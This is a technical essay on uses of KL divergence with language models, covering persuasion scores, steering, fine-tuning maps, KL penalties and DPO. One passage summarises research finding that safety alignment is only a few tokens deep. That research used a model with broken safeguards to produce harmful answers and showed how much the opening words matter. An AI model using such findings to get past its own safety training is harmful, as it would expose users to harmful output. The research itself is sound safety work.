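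The word "the" scores 0.04 because it can appear near almost any word, while "dicrostonyx", a genus of lemmings, scores 10.31. Multiplying a word's divergence by its count in a document picked out keywords better than either the count alone or the count times the entropy of the neighbouring words in 10 of 15 collections of documents.

Some of the high scores are sampling error. A word that occurs ten times has few neighbours, and their frequencies would differ from the overall ones even if the words were in random order. Oyama and colleagues shuffled the corpus, which removes every real association, and subtracted the divergence that remained. The corrected scores were better at separating proper nouns from verbs, improving from 0.65 to 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

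Estimating a language model's probabilities by counting sampled answers introduces the same error. If a model chooses among five equally likely answers and a prompt has no effect, the answer frequencies in 20 samples will still diverge from the true probabilities by about 0.1 nats on average.

Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) applied the mutual-information identity to prompts in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*. They put a statement such as "The capital of Slovenia is Oz" before a question and computed the KL divergence of the model's answer distribution from its average over contexts. They called this divergence the context's persuasion score. The mean persuasion score over contexts equals the mutual information between context and answer, and they called it the question's susceptibility score.

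The experiments used six models from the open Pythia family, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The questions covered 122 kinds of facts, with 600 contexts for each, and the next-token distribution approximated the distribution over whole answers. Contexts that mentioned the subject of the question usually had higher persuasion scores than contexts that didn't. Depending on the model, the difference was significant for 95–100% of the open questions and 83–100% of the yes-or-no questions. In one model studied more closely, questions about familiar subjects were less susceptible to context.

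A context can have a high persuasion score even when the model does not give the answer it suggests. For one Pythia model, Du and colleagues compared contexts that produced the suggested answer with contexts that left the original answer in place. The successful contexts had significantly higher scores for 59% of open questions, but for only 34% of yes-or-no questions.

KL divergence measures how far a model's predictions move but not in which direction, a limitation that Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025) explain in *How Persuasive is Your Context?*. Suppose a model rates a film at one star with probability 0.9, and at two stars or five stars with probability 0.05 each. The divergence is the same whether a review moves 0.4 of the probability from one star to two or from one star to five.

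Nguyen and colleagues instead choose a target answer and measure how much closer the context brings the model to it. They use the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest total, over all ways of turning one distribution into the other, of the probability moved between each pair of answers times the distance set for that pair. If the target is five stars, moving probability from one star to two therefore counts for less than moving it from one to five.

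They also describe the persuasion score as comparing the model's answers before and after it sees the context. That would make the baseline the answer with no context, whereas the 2024 definition uses the average over contexts. By the identity above, the mean persuasion score equals the susceptibility score only if the two baselines are the same.

### A shallow predictor as the baseline

Both distributions can also be computed from the same text. Some models include a shallow module that predicts upcoming tokens with little compute, which helps speed up generation. Herrmann, Alcaide and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Token Divergence*, compute KL(full model ‖ shallow module) at each token. A large value means the shallow module's prediction differs greatly from the full model's, which they interpret as a sign that the full model did more computation.

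They tested this on Xiaomi's MiMo-7B, using mathematics problems graded from level 1 to level 5. On the worked solutions supplied with the problems, the divergence had a correlation of 0.179 with difficulty, a real but weak relationship that accounts for about 3% of the variation. The ordinary prediction loss had a correlation of −0.249 with difficulty, so the text of harder solutions was, if anything, easier to predict.

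The model also wrote ten solutions to each problem. In random pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution, the correct one had the lower divergence 67.1% of the time and the lower prediction loss 73.3% of the time. When one solution was lower on both measures, it was correct 80.4% of the time. Higher divergence, interpreted here as more computation, therefore did not mean better reasoning.

A trivial computation can also produce a large divergence. Herrmann and colleagues describe a model trained on sequences that contain either random tokens or a single repeated token. Learning which kind of sequence it has been given takes one bit of information, but changes the model's prediction from uniform to certain. With GPT-2's vocabulary, the new prediction diverges by 10.8 nats from that of a module that has not seen the deciding token. Giving the module access to the latest token removes most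 of this effect. The measure still depends on the module's strength. A very strong module would bring the divergence close to zero, and a very weak one would add little to the ordinary loss.

### Personas and edited prompts

Changing one detail of a prompt also changes its wording, and wording affects a model's output. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they only paraphrased one sentence, it changed its answer 14.1% of the time.

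They therefore use paraphrases as a control. For each prompt, they compute KL(original ‖ edited) over the possible answers, once for the edit of interest and once for a paraphrase that changes a similar share of the tokens. They match the share because longer edits have larger effects. On one question about whether patients could manage at home, the rate of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as the share of tokens changed by the paraphrase rose from 5% to 60%.

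Yang and colleagues reran an earlier study of 100 clinical cases on two Llama models, editing the patient's gender and the writing style. Only 5 of 120 tests showed a significantly larger effect than paraphrasing, and all five were for colourful language on the smaller model. Fourteen of 24 effects could be distinguished from the randomness of repeated sampling, but 12 of those 14 could not be distinguished from the effect of paraphrasing.

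With 100 cases, a non-significant result is weak evidence that an edit has no effect, and a paraphrase that accidentally changes the meaning makes a real effect harder to detect. The control can still detect an effect when the effect is strong or the sample is large. When the question was whether the patient was male, swapping the gender raised the divergence by 7.67 more than paraphrasing did.

Swapping the gender in 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses raised the divergence for Qwen3-32B by 0.022 more than paraphrasing them did, a small but clearly significant difference. The model's choice of profession changed only 0.7 percentage points more often than it did with paraphrasing. Finding the direction of the effect required a separate regression, which showed that making the person female lowered the log odds of "professor" by about 0.5.

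Recent experiments with personas report changes in behaviour instead of KL divergence, and the size of the effect depends heavily on the measure. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) compares 16 identities with a base identity, changing only the words for the persona. For a student described in negative terms, the probability of the correct answer changed by an average of −0.0027. Shifts on individual questions can be larger than such an average, because gains on some questions cancel losses on others. KL divergence is never negative, so averaging it across questions avoids this cancellation.

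Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*. They ran eight models on the same tasks with and without a persona, based on logs of real role-play. The personas made expert content deeper but lowered strict instruction-following accuracy by 17 to 30 points in every model.

Pinsker's inequality gives a minimum divergence for these figures. A fall of 17 points requires a mean sequence-level divergence of at least 0.06 nats, and a fall of 30 points requires at least 0.18. The actual divergence could be far larger, because changes in wording also add to it.

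Personas can also differ from one another less than their descriptions suggest. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) used a different persona prompt for each of a model's 30 responses to a question about likelihood, and the responses still varied less than people's did. The personas' average KL divergence from their pooled distribution is the mutual information between persona and response. It cannot exceed the entropy of the pooled responses, so a narrow spread limits how far the personas can be from that distribution on average. They could all still be far from the model's default.

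A context can shift a model's output without mentioning a persona. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) compared the films that five models recommended after conversations containing cues to the user's race, gender or age with those they recommended after matched neutral conversations. The study tested nine kinds of cue, with 50 pairs of conversations for each. Depending on the model, four to seven kinds of cue shifted the recommendations significantly.

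When a conversation contained two kinds of cue, the shift was 28–38% smaller than the sum of the shifts each kind produced alone. Yan and colleagues measured these shifts by comparing the films' plot summaries, so the percentages do not apply to KL divergence. Steering vectors show that KL divergences do not simply add up either.

### Steering vectors

How far a steering vector moves the distribution depends on which token scores it changes. In the café example, the baseline probability of "tea" is 0.5, and raising its score by 1 gives KL(steered ‖ baseline) of 0.11 nats. Raising the score of a token with a baseline probability of 0.001 by the same amount gives 0.001 nats.

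For small changes, the divergence is also about half the variance of the score changes, so it grows with the square of the vector's length. Raising the score of "tea" by 0.1 gives 0.00125 nats, and raising it by 0.2 gives 0.005, four times as much. Two small vectors that change the scores in the same way therefore produce four times the divergence of one when applied together, while the divergences of two vectors with uncorrelated effects add up. For large changes, the divergence levels off. Raising the score of "tea" by 2 instead of 1 increases it from 0.11 to only 0.33 nats, and it can never exceed 0.69 nats, however much the score rises.

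Entesari and colleagues measured how far several steering methods moved a small model, LFM2.5-1.2B, from its unsteered baseline. For each of 100 prompts, the methods adjusted a separate vector at every token position to raise a reward model's score. The researchers summed the exact token-level KL(steered ‖ unsteered) along responses from the unsteered model, so the totals are not sequence-level divergences.

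| Method | Reward of best response | Final vector length | Final divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering with half-variance penalty | 9.60 | 340 | 47.5 |
| AISP, an earlier steering method | 9.28 | 2,632 | 303.9 |
| Steering without a penalty | 9.31 | 475 | 162.2 |
| Steering with direct KL penalty | 8.49 | 459 | 120.1 |
| Steering with penalty on vector length | 8.39 | 48 | 0.92 |
| Best of 256 unsteered responses | 8.89 | – | – |

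The length of the vectors is a poor measure of the divergence. AISP's vectors were more than five times as long as those from steering without a penalty, but its divergence was less than twice as large. The totals cover whole responses of up to 512 tokens. At that length, 47.5 nats is about 0.09 per token and 303.9 nats is about 0.59.

More divergence did not reliably bring more reward. Steering with the half-variance penalty produced the highest reward, with less than a third of the divergence of unpenalised steering, but the direct KL penalty led to a lower reward than choosing the best of 256 unsteered responses. The direct penalty depends on how each vector changes later tokens, and sampled estimates of that effect can be very noisy. Entesari and colleagues did not establish whether this noise caused the poor result.

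The table is also weak evidence for ranking the methods. It contains one configuration of each, and the top two differed in reward by 0.3, while the standard deviation across prompts was about 3. The same reward model guided the steering and scored the responses. The table reports the reward for the best response found at any point in the search but the divergence for the final vectors, so a method could find its best response early and then drift further from the baseline without improving on it.

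An outsider who suspects a company of undisclosed steering can often see only the model's text, not its probabilities. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) proposes measuring KL(served ‖ reference) when the probabilities are available and comparing the meanings of many sampled responses when they are not. Either method can show that the served system differs from the reference, but a hidden prompt, a steering vector and a change to the weights could all produce the same difference.

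## Where in a text does a fine-tuned model differ from its base model?

Suppose a fine-tuned model diverges from its base model by 10 nats over a 1,000-token response, an average of 0.01 nats per token. That average could come from a difference of 0.01 nats at every position, too little to notice at any single word, or from a clear difference of 1 nat at each of ten positions and none at the other 990. To tell these cases apart, researchers run both models on a finished response and compare their next-token distributions at each position.

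### Early maps: style and opening words

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) compared three pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters. Each pair had a base model (Llama-2 in two pairs, Mistral in the third) and a version of it trained to act as an assistant. The assistant always chose its most likely token, and they checked how the base model ranked that token after the same preceding text. In 1,000 responses from the Llama-2 assistant, the base model also ranked the token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. Across the three pairs, 5–7% of tokens fell outside the top three.

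Many of the tokens where the models differed were words of style or caution, such as "However", "Thank" and "cannot". Factual words mostly appeared where the models agreed. Lin and colleagues concluded that the fine-tuning mainly teaches a style of answering and that the knowledge comes from the base model.

Ranks are a crude measure of change, though. In the café example, "tea" is the first choice in both distributions, so it would count as unshifted despite a divergence of 0.60 nats. If fine-tuning swaps the probabilities of two tokens at 0.51 and 0.49, the first choice changes but the divergence is only 0.0008 nats. The base model is also given the assistant's text up to each position, so its agreement late in a response doesn't mean that it would have produced the preceding text by itself.

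Lin and colleagues also measured KL divergence directly and found that it fell as the response went on. Qi, Panda and colleagues found a similar pattern in safety training in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). They used a version of GPT-3.5 whose safeguards had been broken to generate harmful answers to 330 harmful instructions, then computed KL(safety-trained ‖ base) at each token of those answers. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later.

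Neither model in each pair wrote these answers, so the values measure only how differently the safety-trained model and its base model continue a harmful answer that has already begun. The difference was small after the first few tokens.

A second experiment tested how much the opening words matter. The base Llama model gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the instructions and the base Gemma model to 85.4%. When Qi and colleagues started every response with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. Training can therefore make a model appear safe by changing little more than the first few words of its responses. Qi and colleagues explain that training might change little else because people who write examples for SFT rarely show a refusal that follows a harmful opening, and a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening during reinforcement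 learning.

Later training methods have produced changes deeper in the response. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains a model to reason about safety before it answers, and measures KL(safety-trained ‖ base) at each position. The divergence stayed high well past the first tokens on safety data and remained low on general data. Safety training therefore does not have to produce the shallow pattern. But high divergence late in a response shows only that the trained model continues differently from the base model, so the safety of its continuation must be tested separately.

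### Reinforcement learning on mathematics

*Sparse but Critical* examines a different kind of training, in which a model solves mathematics problems and an automatic checker scores its final answers. The Qwen Pilot Team compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning. One was trained with DAPO, which has no KL penalty and only loosely limits how far an update can raise a token's probability. The other, SimpleRL, was trained with a more tightly constrained method.

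Each trained version wrote 32 responses to every problem from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. At each position, the team computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the trained and base models, which is at most 0.69 nats. They counted a position as high-divergence if the value was above 0.10, which is about the divergence when one token's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and another's falls from 0.5 to 0.1.

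On the 2024 problems, the divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. The two versions had different training data, so the gap between them can't be attributed to the constraints alone. In a closer comparison, two DAPO runs of a smaller model used the same data and differed only in the limit on upward updates. The tighter limit left more positions almost unchanged but produced larger divergences at those that did change.

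Some of the zeros come from truncation. The team mostly compared distributions cut off at top-p 0.7. If both models give the same token a probability above 0.7, truncation leaves only that token in each distribution, and the divergence is zero. A rise from 0.75 to 0.99 would not be detected, although the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the full distributions would be 0.08 nats if there were only one other token. The team repeated the analysis with estimates of the full distributions and still found almost no change at most positions.

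The average divergence was highest near the start of a response, fell through the middle and rose modestly at the end. The team links the early peak to choosing an approach and the later rise to formatting the answer and stopping. But individual responses varied widely, and isolated spikes could appear anywhere in the text.

High-divergence tokens included common function words, words used in reasoning and fragments of equations, while numerals and operators were more typical of low-divergence positions. The word alone does not determine the divergence, since "the" was among the most frequent tokens at high-divergence positions but had a low divergence in most of its occurrences.

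Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *ReMiT*, found a related pattern in training text that neither model had written. The trained model predicted the next token better than the base model mainly at words such as "Therefore" and "So", and at some verbs that introduce a logical step. This finding comes from inspecting highlighted examples, and it is based on the probability of one token at each position, not the whole distribution.

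Reinforcement learning mostly promoted tokens that were already plausible under the base model, even at high-divergence positions. At these positions, the trained model's top-ranked token was among the base model's top three over 80% of the time for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL. Only about 5% of DAPO's top-ranked tokens at these positions had a base probability below 0.01, and almost none of SimpleRL's did. The Qwen Pilot Team cautions that these rare promotions could still matter, since DAPO, the stronger model, made more of them.

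Fine-tuning tends to change a model's predictions most where the model is uncertain. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's report, measured how much reinforcement learning changed the log probability of each token in mathematics text. The top 5% of tokens accounted for 49.9% of the total change. The size of the change had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the model's entropy, which measures its uncertainty about the next token.

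Part of that correlation follows from how the measure is defined. If a token has a probability of 0.99, training can raise its log probability by at most 0.01, whereas a token at 0.5 can gain up to 0.69. A confident prediction can still change greatly if training lowers the probability of the favoured token. The Qwen Pilot Team found such reversals under DAPO, while SimpleRL's changes were more concentrated where the base model had been uncertain.

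### SFT and other kinds of training

For comparison, the Qwen Pilot Team trained the same base model by SFT on 42,000 examples from a collection of solutions by DeepSeek-R1, another company's reasoning model. SFT produced more high-divergence positions and larger divergences than DAPO. The divergence was again highest near the start but remained elevated throughout the response. SFT also promoted tokens from outside the base model's top three more often than DAPO did.

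The SFT and DAPO models differed in both their training method and the source of the solutions they were trained on. The SFT model imitated another model's solutions, while the DAPO model learned from its own. The result therefore does not show how SFT would have changed the model if the training answers had been closer to what the model itself would write.

*The Imitation Game* (2026) reports a similar contrast using the ranks from Lin and colleagues. After SFT, 78.9% of tokens were still the base model's first choice and 5.5% fell outside its top three. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, shifted fewer tokens. The SFT figures are close to those of Lin and colleagues, who took theirs as evidence that training changes little. *The Imitation Game* describes its SFT results as broad shifts because it compares them with GRPO.

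Some reinforcement learning methods also change many positions. *Rebellious Student* (2026) tests RLRT, a variant designed to make a model explore unfamiliar lines of reasoning. At the same Jensen–Shannon divergence threshold of 0.1, the paper found far more high-divergence positions under RLRT than under GRPO. RLRT also moved tokens that were very unlikely under the base model to the top of the ranking.

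### Swapping tokens between the models

A map of divergences does not show which changes improve the answers. SimpleRL's improvement could come from the few large changes, or from tiny shifts spread across the other 98% of positions, with the large ones affecting only the wording. The Qwen Pilot Team tested this by letting the two models write responses together, a procedure they call cross-sampling. In the forward version, the base model writes most of the text:

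1. Both models read the text so far and compute their next-token distributions.
2. If the Jensen–Shannon divergence is above a threshold, the software draws the next token from the trained model. Otherwise, it draws from the base model.
3. The software adds the token to the text, and both models read the longer text at the next step.
4. After a set number of draws from the trained model, the base model finishes the response alone.

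The team repeated this with larger and larger limits in step 4 and measured how often the final answers were correct. In the reverse version, the trained model writes most of the text and the base model supplies tokens at high-divergence positions. For Qwen2.5-32B, the thresholds ranged from 0.03 to 0.1 nats.

| Problems | Trained version | Direction | Tokens changed per response | Share of tokens | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
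|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | forward | 38 | 3.86% | 8.23% | above 25% |
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | reverse | 29 | 5% | 25.52% | below 8.3% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | forward | 280 | 7.8% | 8.23% | above 44% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | reverse | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | below 8.5% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | forward | 13 | 1.53% | 5.3% | above 14% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | reverse | 31 | 4.73% | 12.71% | below 4% |
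| AIME 2025 | DAPO | forward | 230 | 6.47% | 5% | above 33% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | reverse | 181 | 9.89% | 32% | below 4.5% |

The counts leave out draws that didn't change the token. In the first row, the trained model supplied 75 tokens per response, but 37 of them matched the base model's draw.

In the forward runs, the base model wrote every token where the divergence was small, and accuracy still rose to about the trained model's level. In the reverse runs, the trained model wrote those tokens, and accuracy fell to about the base model's level. These results show that the choices at high-divergence positions cause most of the improvement. Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps grew, so no single token was responsible for the whole improvement.

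As a control, the team inserted the trained model's tokens at random positions, and accuracy improved only slowly. The models agree at most positions, so many of these swaps left the token unchanged. The control shows that the disagreements matter, but it does not compare large ones with an equal number of smaller ones.

The design guarantees some recovery. With a threshold of zero, the trained model would supply every token for which the distributions differ, and the mixed text would follow exactly the trained model's distribution. For higher thresholds, the chain rule bounds KL(mixed ‖ trained). If the rule switches whenever KL(base ‖ trained) exceeds 0.03 nats, each token left to the base model adds at most 0.03 nats to that total. With 950 such tokens, the total could reach 28.5 nats, which is too much to guarantee similar accuracy, so the experiment was needed to show that so few swaps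 are enough.

*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested a system in which the base model always chose its most likely token and software replaced that token wherever the trained model preferred another. The system matched the trained model's accuracy exactly on every pair of models. This result looks cleaner but is weaker evidence, because replacing every disagreement necessarily reproduces the trained model's response token for token. It is more informative that only 1–4% of tokens had to be changed. Choosing the positions by the base model's uncertainty alone also recovered most of the accuracy gain.

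*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) avoids that guarantee by sampling from the base model wherever the two models' first choices agree. The trained model's choice replaced the base model's at about 4% of positions. According to the paper, the gains from different groups of swaps should not be added up, since their effects can overlap. For example, an early swap may lead to a solution that doesn't need a later one.

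### Does the base model already have the ability?

The Qwen Pilot Team conclude that training steers the base model towards reasoning already accessible to it. Cross-sampling only partly supports this, because the trained model reads the whole text, determines where to intervene, and can supply hundreds of tokens, which could contain the steps the base model would have missed.

In *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026), a base model with 0.6 billion parameters recovered most of the performance of a reasoning model with 8 billion when the larger model supplied about 8% of the tokens. This could work even if the smaller model lacked the larger one's ability.

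A fixed opening is a better test because it contains nothing about the problem. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) started every response from the base model Olmo-3-7B with the same two tokens. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the version trained by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning had made such openings more likely, and its changes were concentrated at the first few token positions. In this case, the base model could already solve most of the problems, and training mainly made it begin in a way that led to a solution.

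Another limitation of the reverse experiments is that some of the damage might come from interrupting the trained model's line of reasoning with another model's words. The base model's replacement tokens were mostly plausible, and readers would often consider them interchangeable with the originals, but a few dozen were enough to ruin the solutions. On the 2025 problems, accuracy after the reverse swaps was below the base model's own in both cases, which is hard to explain only by the loss of what training had added. However, the differences are only about a point and could be chance.

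Divergence may not be the best guide to which tokens matter, because neither KL nor Jensen–Shannon divergence records whether a token became more or less likely. *Beyond Magnitude* (Huang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) identified important tokens by the change in their log probability, including its direction. In token-replacement tests, this method picked out the tokens that affected reasoning better than measures of the size of the change alone.

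### Supported and unsupported claims

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-3-12B-IT to retract or correct its own false claims. Another language model with web search checked the claims in responses to factual questions and labelled each as supported or unsupported. For each response, the researchers averaged the token-level KL divergence separately over the supported and unsupported claims.

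| Who wrote the text | Order | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | KL(base ‖ trained) | 0.0127 nats per token | 0.0166 nats per token |
| Trained model | KL(trained ‖ base) | 0.0151 nats per token | 0.0187 nats per token |

The divergence was 31% higher on unsupported claims in the base model's text and 24% higher on those in the trained model's text. The two rows use different texts and put the models in opposite orders in the KL divergence, so comparing them reveals little.

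The standard deviations across responses were 0.007 to 0.012 nats, two to three times the gaps between supported and unsupported claims. With about a thousand prompts in the test set, the differences between the averages are unlikely to be due to chance. But the values overlap too much to identify a false claim from its divergence.

The higher divergence that Prasad and colleagues found on unsupported claims could come from the base model's uncertainty, even if training did nothing specific to false statements. A model may be less certain of its next word when it is making something up, and in the mathematics experiments the uncertain predictions tended to change most. Prasad and colleagues did not test this explanation by comparing claims about which the base model was equally uncertain.

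## What does a KL penalty do during fine-tuning?

A KL penalty puts a price on departing from the reference model, so training favours a departure only where the reward is worth the price. With r for the reward, π for the policy and ρ for the reference model, the objective for each prompt is

E[ r(y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ ρ), where the responses y come from π

This is the objective that Ziegler and colleagues used, written as an average. It has an exact solution, which shows how far a given β lets the model depart from its baseline.

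### The best policy under the penalty

To find the solution, write the divergence as an average over responses from π and take out a factor of −β:

E[ r(y) ] − β · E[ log( π(y) / ρ(y) ) ] = −β · E[ log π(y) − log( ρ(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ) ]

The product ρ(y) · exp(r(y)/β) has a value for every response, but these values do not sum to one. Let Z be their sum, and divide by it to get a proper distribution:

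π\*(y) = ρ(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective then equals β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*). Z does not depend on the policy, so the objective is highest when KL(π ‖ π\*) is zero. The best policy is therefore π\*, the reference distribution with each probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and rescaled to sum to 1.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B. The reference model gives A a probability of 0.9 and B 0.1, and the rewards are 0 for A and 1 for B. At β = 1, A's value stays at 0.9 and B's grows by a factor of 2.72, from 0.1 to 0.27. Dividing both by their sum, 1.17, gives new probabilities of 0.77 for A and 0.23 for B.

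| β | Factor for B | Best probability of B | KL(policy ‖ reference) | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.23 | 0.07 nats | 0.16 |
| 0.3 | 28 | 0.76 | 1.21 nats | 0.39 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 0.9996 | 2.30 nats | 0.77 |

Lowering β further changes almost nothing, because B already has nearly all the probability and the divergence cannot exceed −log 0.1, which is 2.303 nats.

The rewards enter the formula only through r/β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. With β at 0.1, the penalty is twice as strict for rewards of 0 and 1 as for rewards of −1 and 1, because the gap between the rewards is half as large. A published β is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards.

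Responses with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities. If a checker only marks solutions right or wrong, the best policy makes all correct solutions more likely by the same factor, so one that was twice as likely as another stays twice as likely.

The formula also shows when the penalty stops protecting against strange outputs. If a response has a reference probability of one in a million and a reward 1 higher than every other response, the best policy produces it about 2% of the time at β = 0.1 and about 99.8% of the time at β = 0.05. If the reward model gave that high reward by mistake, the model makes a rare error at the higher β and makes it almost every time at the lower one.

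### The Bayesian reading

At β = 1, B's probability rises from 0.1 to 0.23. Someone who gave B a 10% chance would make the same change after seeing evidence 2.72 times as likely under B as under A. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the whole formula this way, with the reference model as the prior, exp(reward/β) as the evidence, and π\* as the posterior. Training minimises KL(policy ‖ posterior), a method statisticians call variational inference.

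On this view, the penalty helps define the target. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or shares it among several if they tie. Korbak and colleagues stress that even a perfect reward would not prevent this collapse. A model trained to write good stories would write the best-scoring story every time. They cite experiments in translation, summarisation, dialogue and other tasks in which maximising reward made text less fluent or less varied.

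The Bayesian view also separates the choice of a target distribution from the method for reaching it. Suppose the only requirement is that a model never swears, and the reference model swears in 5% of its responses. The target is the reference distribution without those responses, and its KL divergence from the reference is −log 0.95, or about 0.05 nats. A developer can train a policy towards that target, or can leave the weights unchanged and resample whenever a response contains swearing. If the result is bad, either the target was wrong or the method did not get close enough to it.

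Korbak and colleagues go further and question whether reinforcement learning is the right framework. They argue that reinforcement learning degenerates without the penalty, and that a related method works about as well as the penalised version without being equivalent to reinforcement learning. This method minimises the divergence in the opposite order, KL(target ‖ policy). They conclude that the success of both methods comes from minimising a divergence.

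The analogy is weakest in how β is set. In ordinary Bayesian inference, a model of how the data arose determines how strong the evidence is. Here the developer chooses β, and the formula doesn't specify whether the same reward should multiply B's odds by 2.72 or by 22,026. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view offers limited guidance on such settings. Evidence from people is also noisy. Labellers in two earlier projects agreed on only 68% and 72% of comparisons.

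### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used the same formula to train on human preferences without a separate reward model. Solving it for the reward gives

r(y) = β · log( π\*(y) / ρ(y) ) + β · log Z

A policy and its reference model therefore imply a reward for every response, up to a constant for each prompt. The constant is a problem, because Z is a sum over every possible response. But human labellers usually compare two responses to the same prompt, and a standard model of such choices, the Bradley–Terry model, uses only the difference between the two rewards. It puts the probability that a labeller prefers one response to another at σ(difference in reward), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The two constants cancel. With w for the preferred response and l for the rejected one, the training loss is

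−log σ( β · log( π(w) / ρ(w) ) − β · log( π(l) / ρ(l) ) )

In the example with two answers, the best policy at β = 1 has a log ratio of 0.84 for B and −0.16 for A. These differ by 1, the same as the difference in reward, so under the Bradley–Terry model labellers would prefer B 73% of the time. With β = 0.1, the same labels would lead to a policy that answers B 99.96% of the time. A policy's probability of giving an answer therefore does not estimate how many people prefer it.

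Training on this loss raises the probability of preferred responses and lowers that of rejected ones. The loss gives more weight to pairs that the policy's implied rewards rank in the wrong order, and a simpler version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. Rafailov and colleagues found that this training matched or outperformed the usual reinforcement learning on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

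The loss contains no term for the divergence. It depends only on the gap between two log ratios, so it stays the same if the policy halves the probabilities of both responses and moves the freed probability to text no labeller has seen. If labellers always prefer the same response in a pair, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, whatever β is. The exact formula applies when there are enough comparisons to determine the preference probabilities. With a finite dataset, a developer has to measure KL(policy ‖ reference) after training, because β does not guarantee its value.

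Many preference datasets contain responses from some other model. When that model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues make a reference model by first training on the preferred responses, so the baseline already depends on the preference data.

### Why a correct estimate can give a wrong gradient

Reinforcement learning moves the model toward the best policy through many small updates, though it may never reach it. Each update follows an estimate of the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights improves the objective fastest. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that letting the software differentiate an estimate of the divergence generally gives the wrong gradient, even if the estimate is correct on average, as k1 and k3 are.

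The policy's probabilities affect KL(policy ‖ reference) both through the log ratio and through how often each response is sampled. When software differentiates a KL estimate computed from samples, it treats those samples as fixed, so the gradient includes the effect on the log ratio but not the effect on sampling.

Developers can bring in the estimate at two places, which correspond to these two effects:

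- **In the loss**, the software differentiates the estimate directly.
- **In the reward**, the software treats the estimate as a plain number and subtracts it from the response's score. Training then makes responses with large estimates less likely.

The full gradient is the sum of the part from the loss and the part from the reward. For k1, which is log π − log ρ, the part from the loss averages to zero. The reference model ρ is frozen, so the derivative of log ρ is zero. The derivative of log π averages to zero over samples from the policy π because the probabilities always sum to one. Placing k1 in the loss therefore adds only noise to the updates, whereas placing it in the reward gives the correct gradient on average.

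The table shows two hypothetical cases for the same pair of answers, in which training has raised the probability of B from 0.1 to either 0.5 or 0.9. For each placement of the penalty, it shows how strongly the penalty pulls B back on average, measured by how fast the penalty grows as the log odds of B increase.

| Placement | Pull when B is at 0.5 | Pull when B is at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward (correct) | 0.55 | 0.40 |
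| k1 in the loss | 0 | 0 |
| k3 in the reward | 0.15 | −0.40 |
| k3 in the loss | 0.40 | 0.80 |

With k3 in the reward, the pull at 0.9 is negative, so the penalty drives the policy further from the reference model. At that point the policy writes A, the answer the reference model favours, only one time in ten. The value of k3 is 5.80 for A and 1.31 for B, so A gets the larger penalty and becomes even rarer. With k1 instead, the value for A is −2.20, which acts as a bonus and makes A more common.

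With k3 in the loss, the penalty's gradient is that of the opposite divergence, KL(reference ‖ policy). This still restrains the policy but balances the penalty against the reward differently. At β = 1 the probability of B settles at 0.32 instead of 0.23, and at β = 0.1 it settles at 0.91 instead of 0.9996. KL(reference ‖ policy) grows without limit as the probability of A approaches zero, so even a weak penalty preserves some probability for A.

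Although k2 is a biased estimate of the divergence, it gives the correct gradient when placed in the loss. The derivative of half the squared log ratio is the log ratio times the derivative of log π, which averages to the gradient of KL(policy ‖ reference).

Many programs apply the penalty to each token of a response separately, which ignores how an early token affects the divergence at later ones. In the two-token café example, "coffee" leads to a further 2 nats at the next token, but a penalty on each token's own divergence does not discourage "coffee" for this. For the same reason, using k3 in the loss does not give the gradient of any sequence-level divergence. It takes its prefixes from the policy, whereas KL(reference ‖ policy) needs prefixes from the reference model. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* extends its Rao-Blackwellised estimator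 to the gradient and proves that the result is unbiased.

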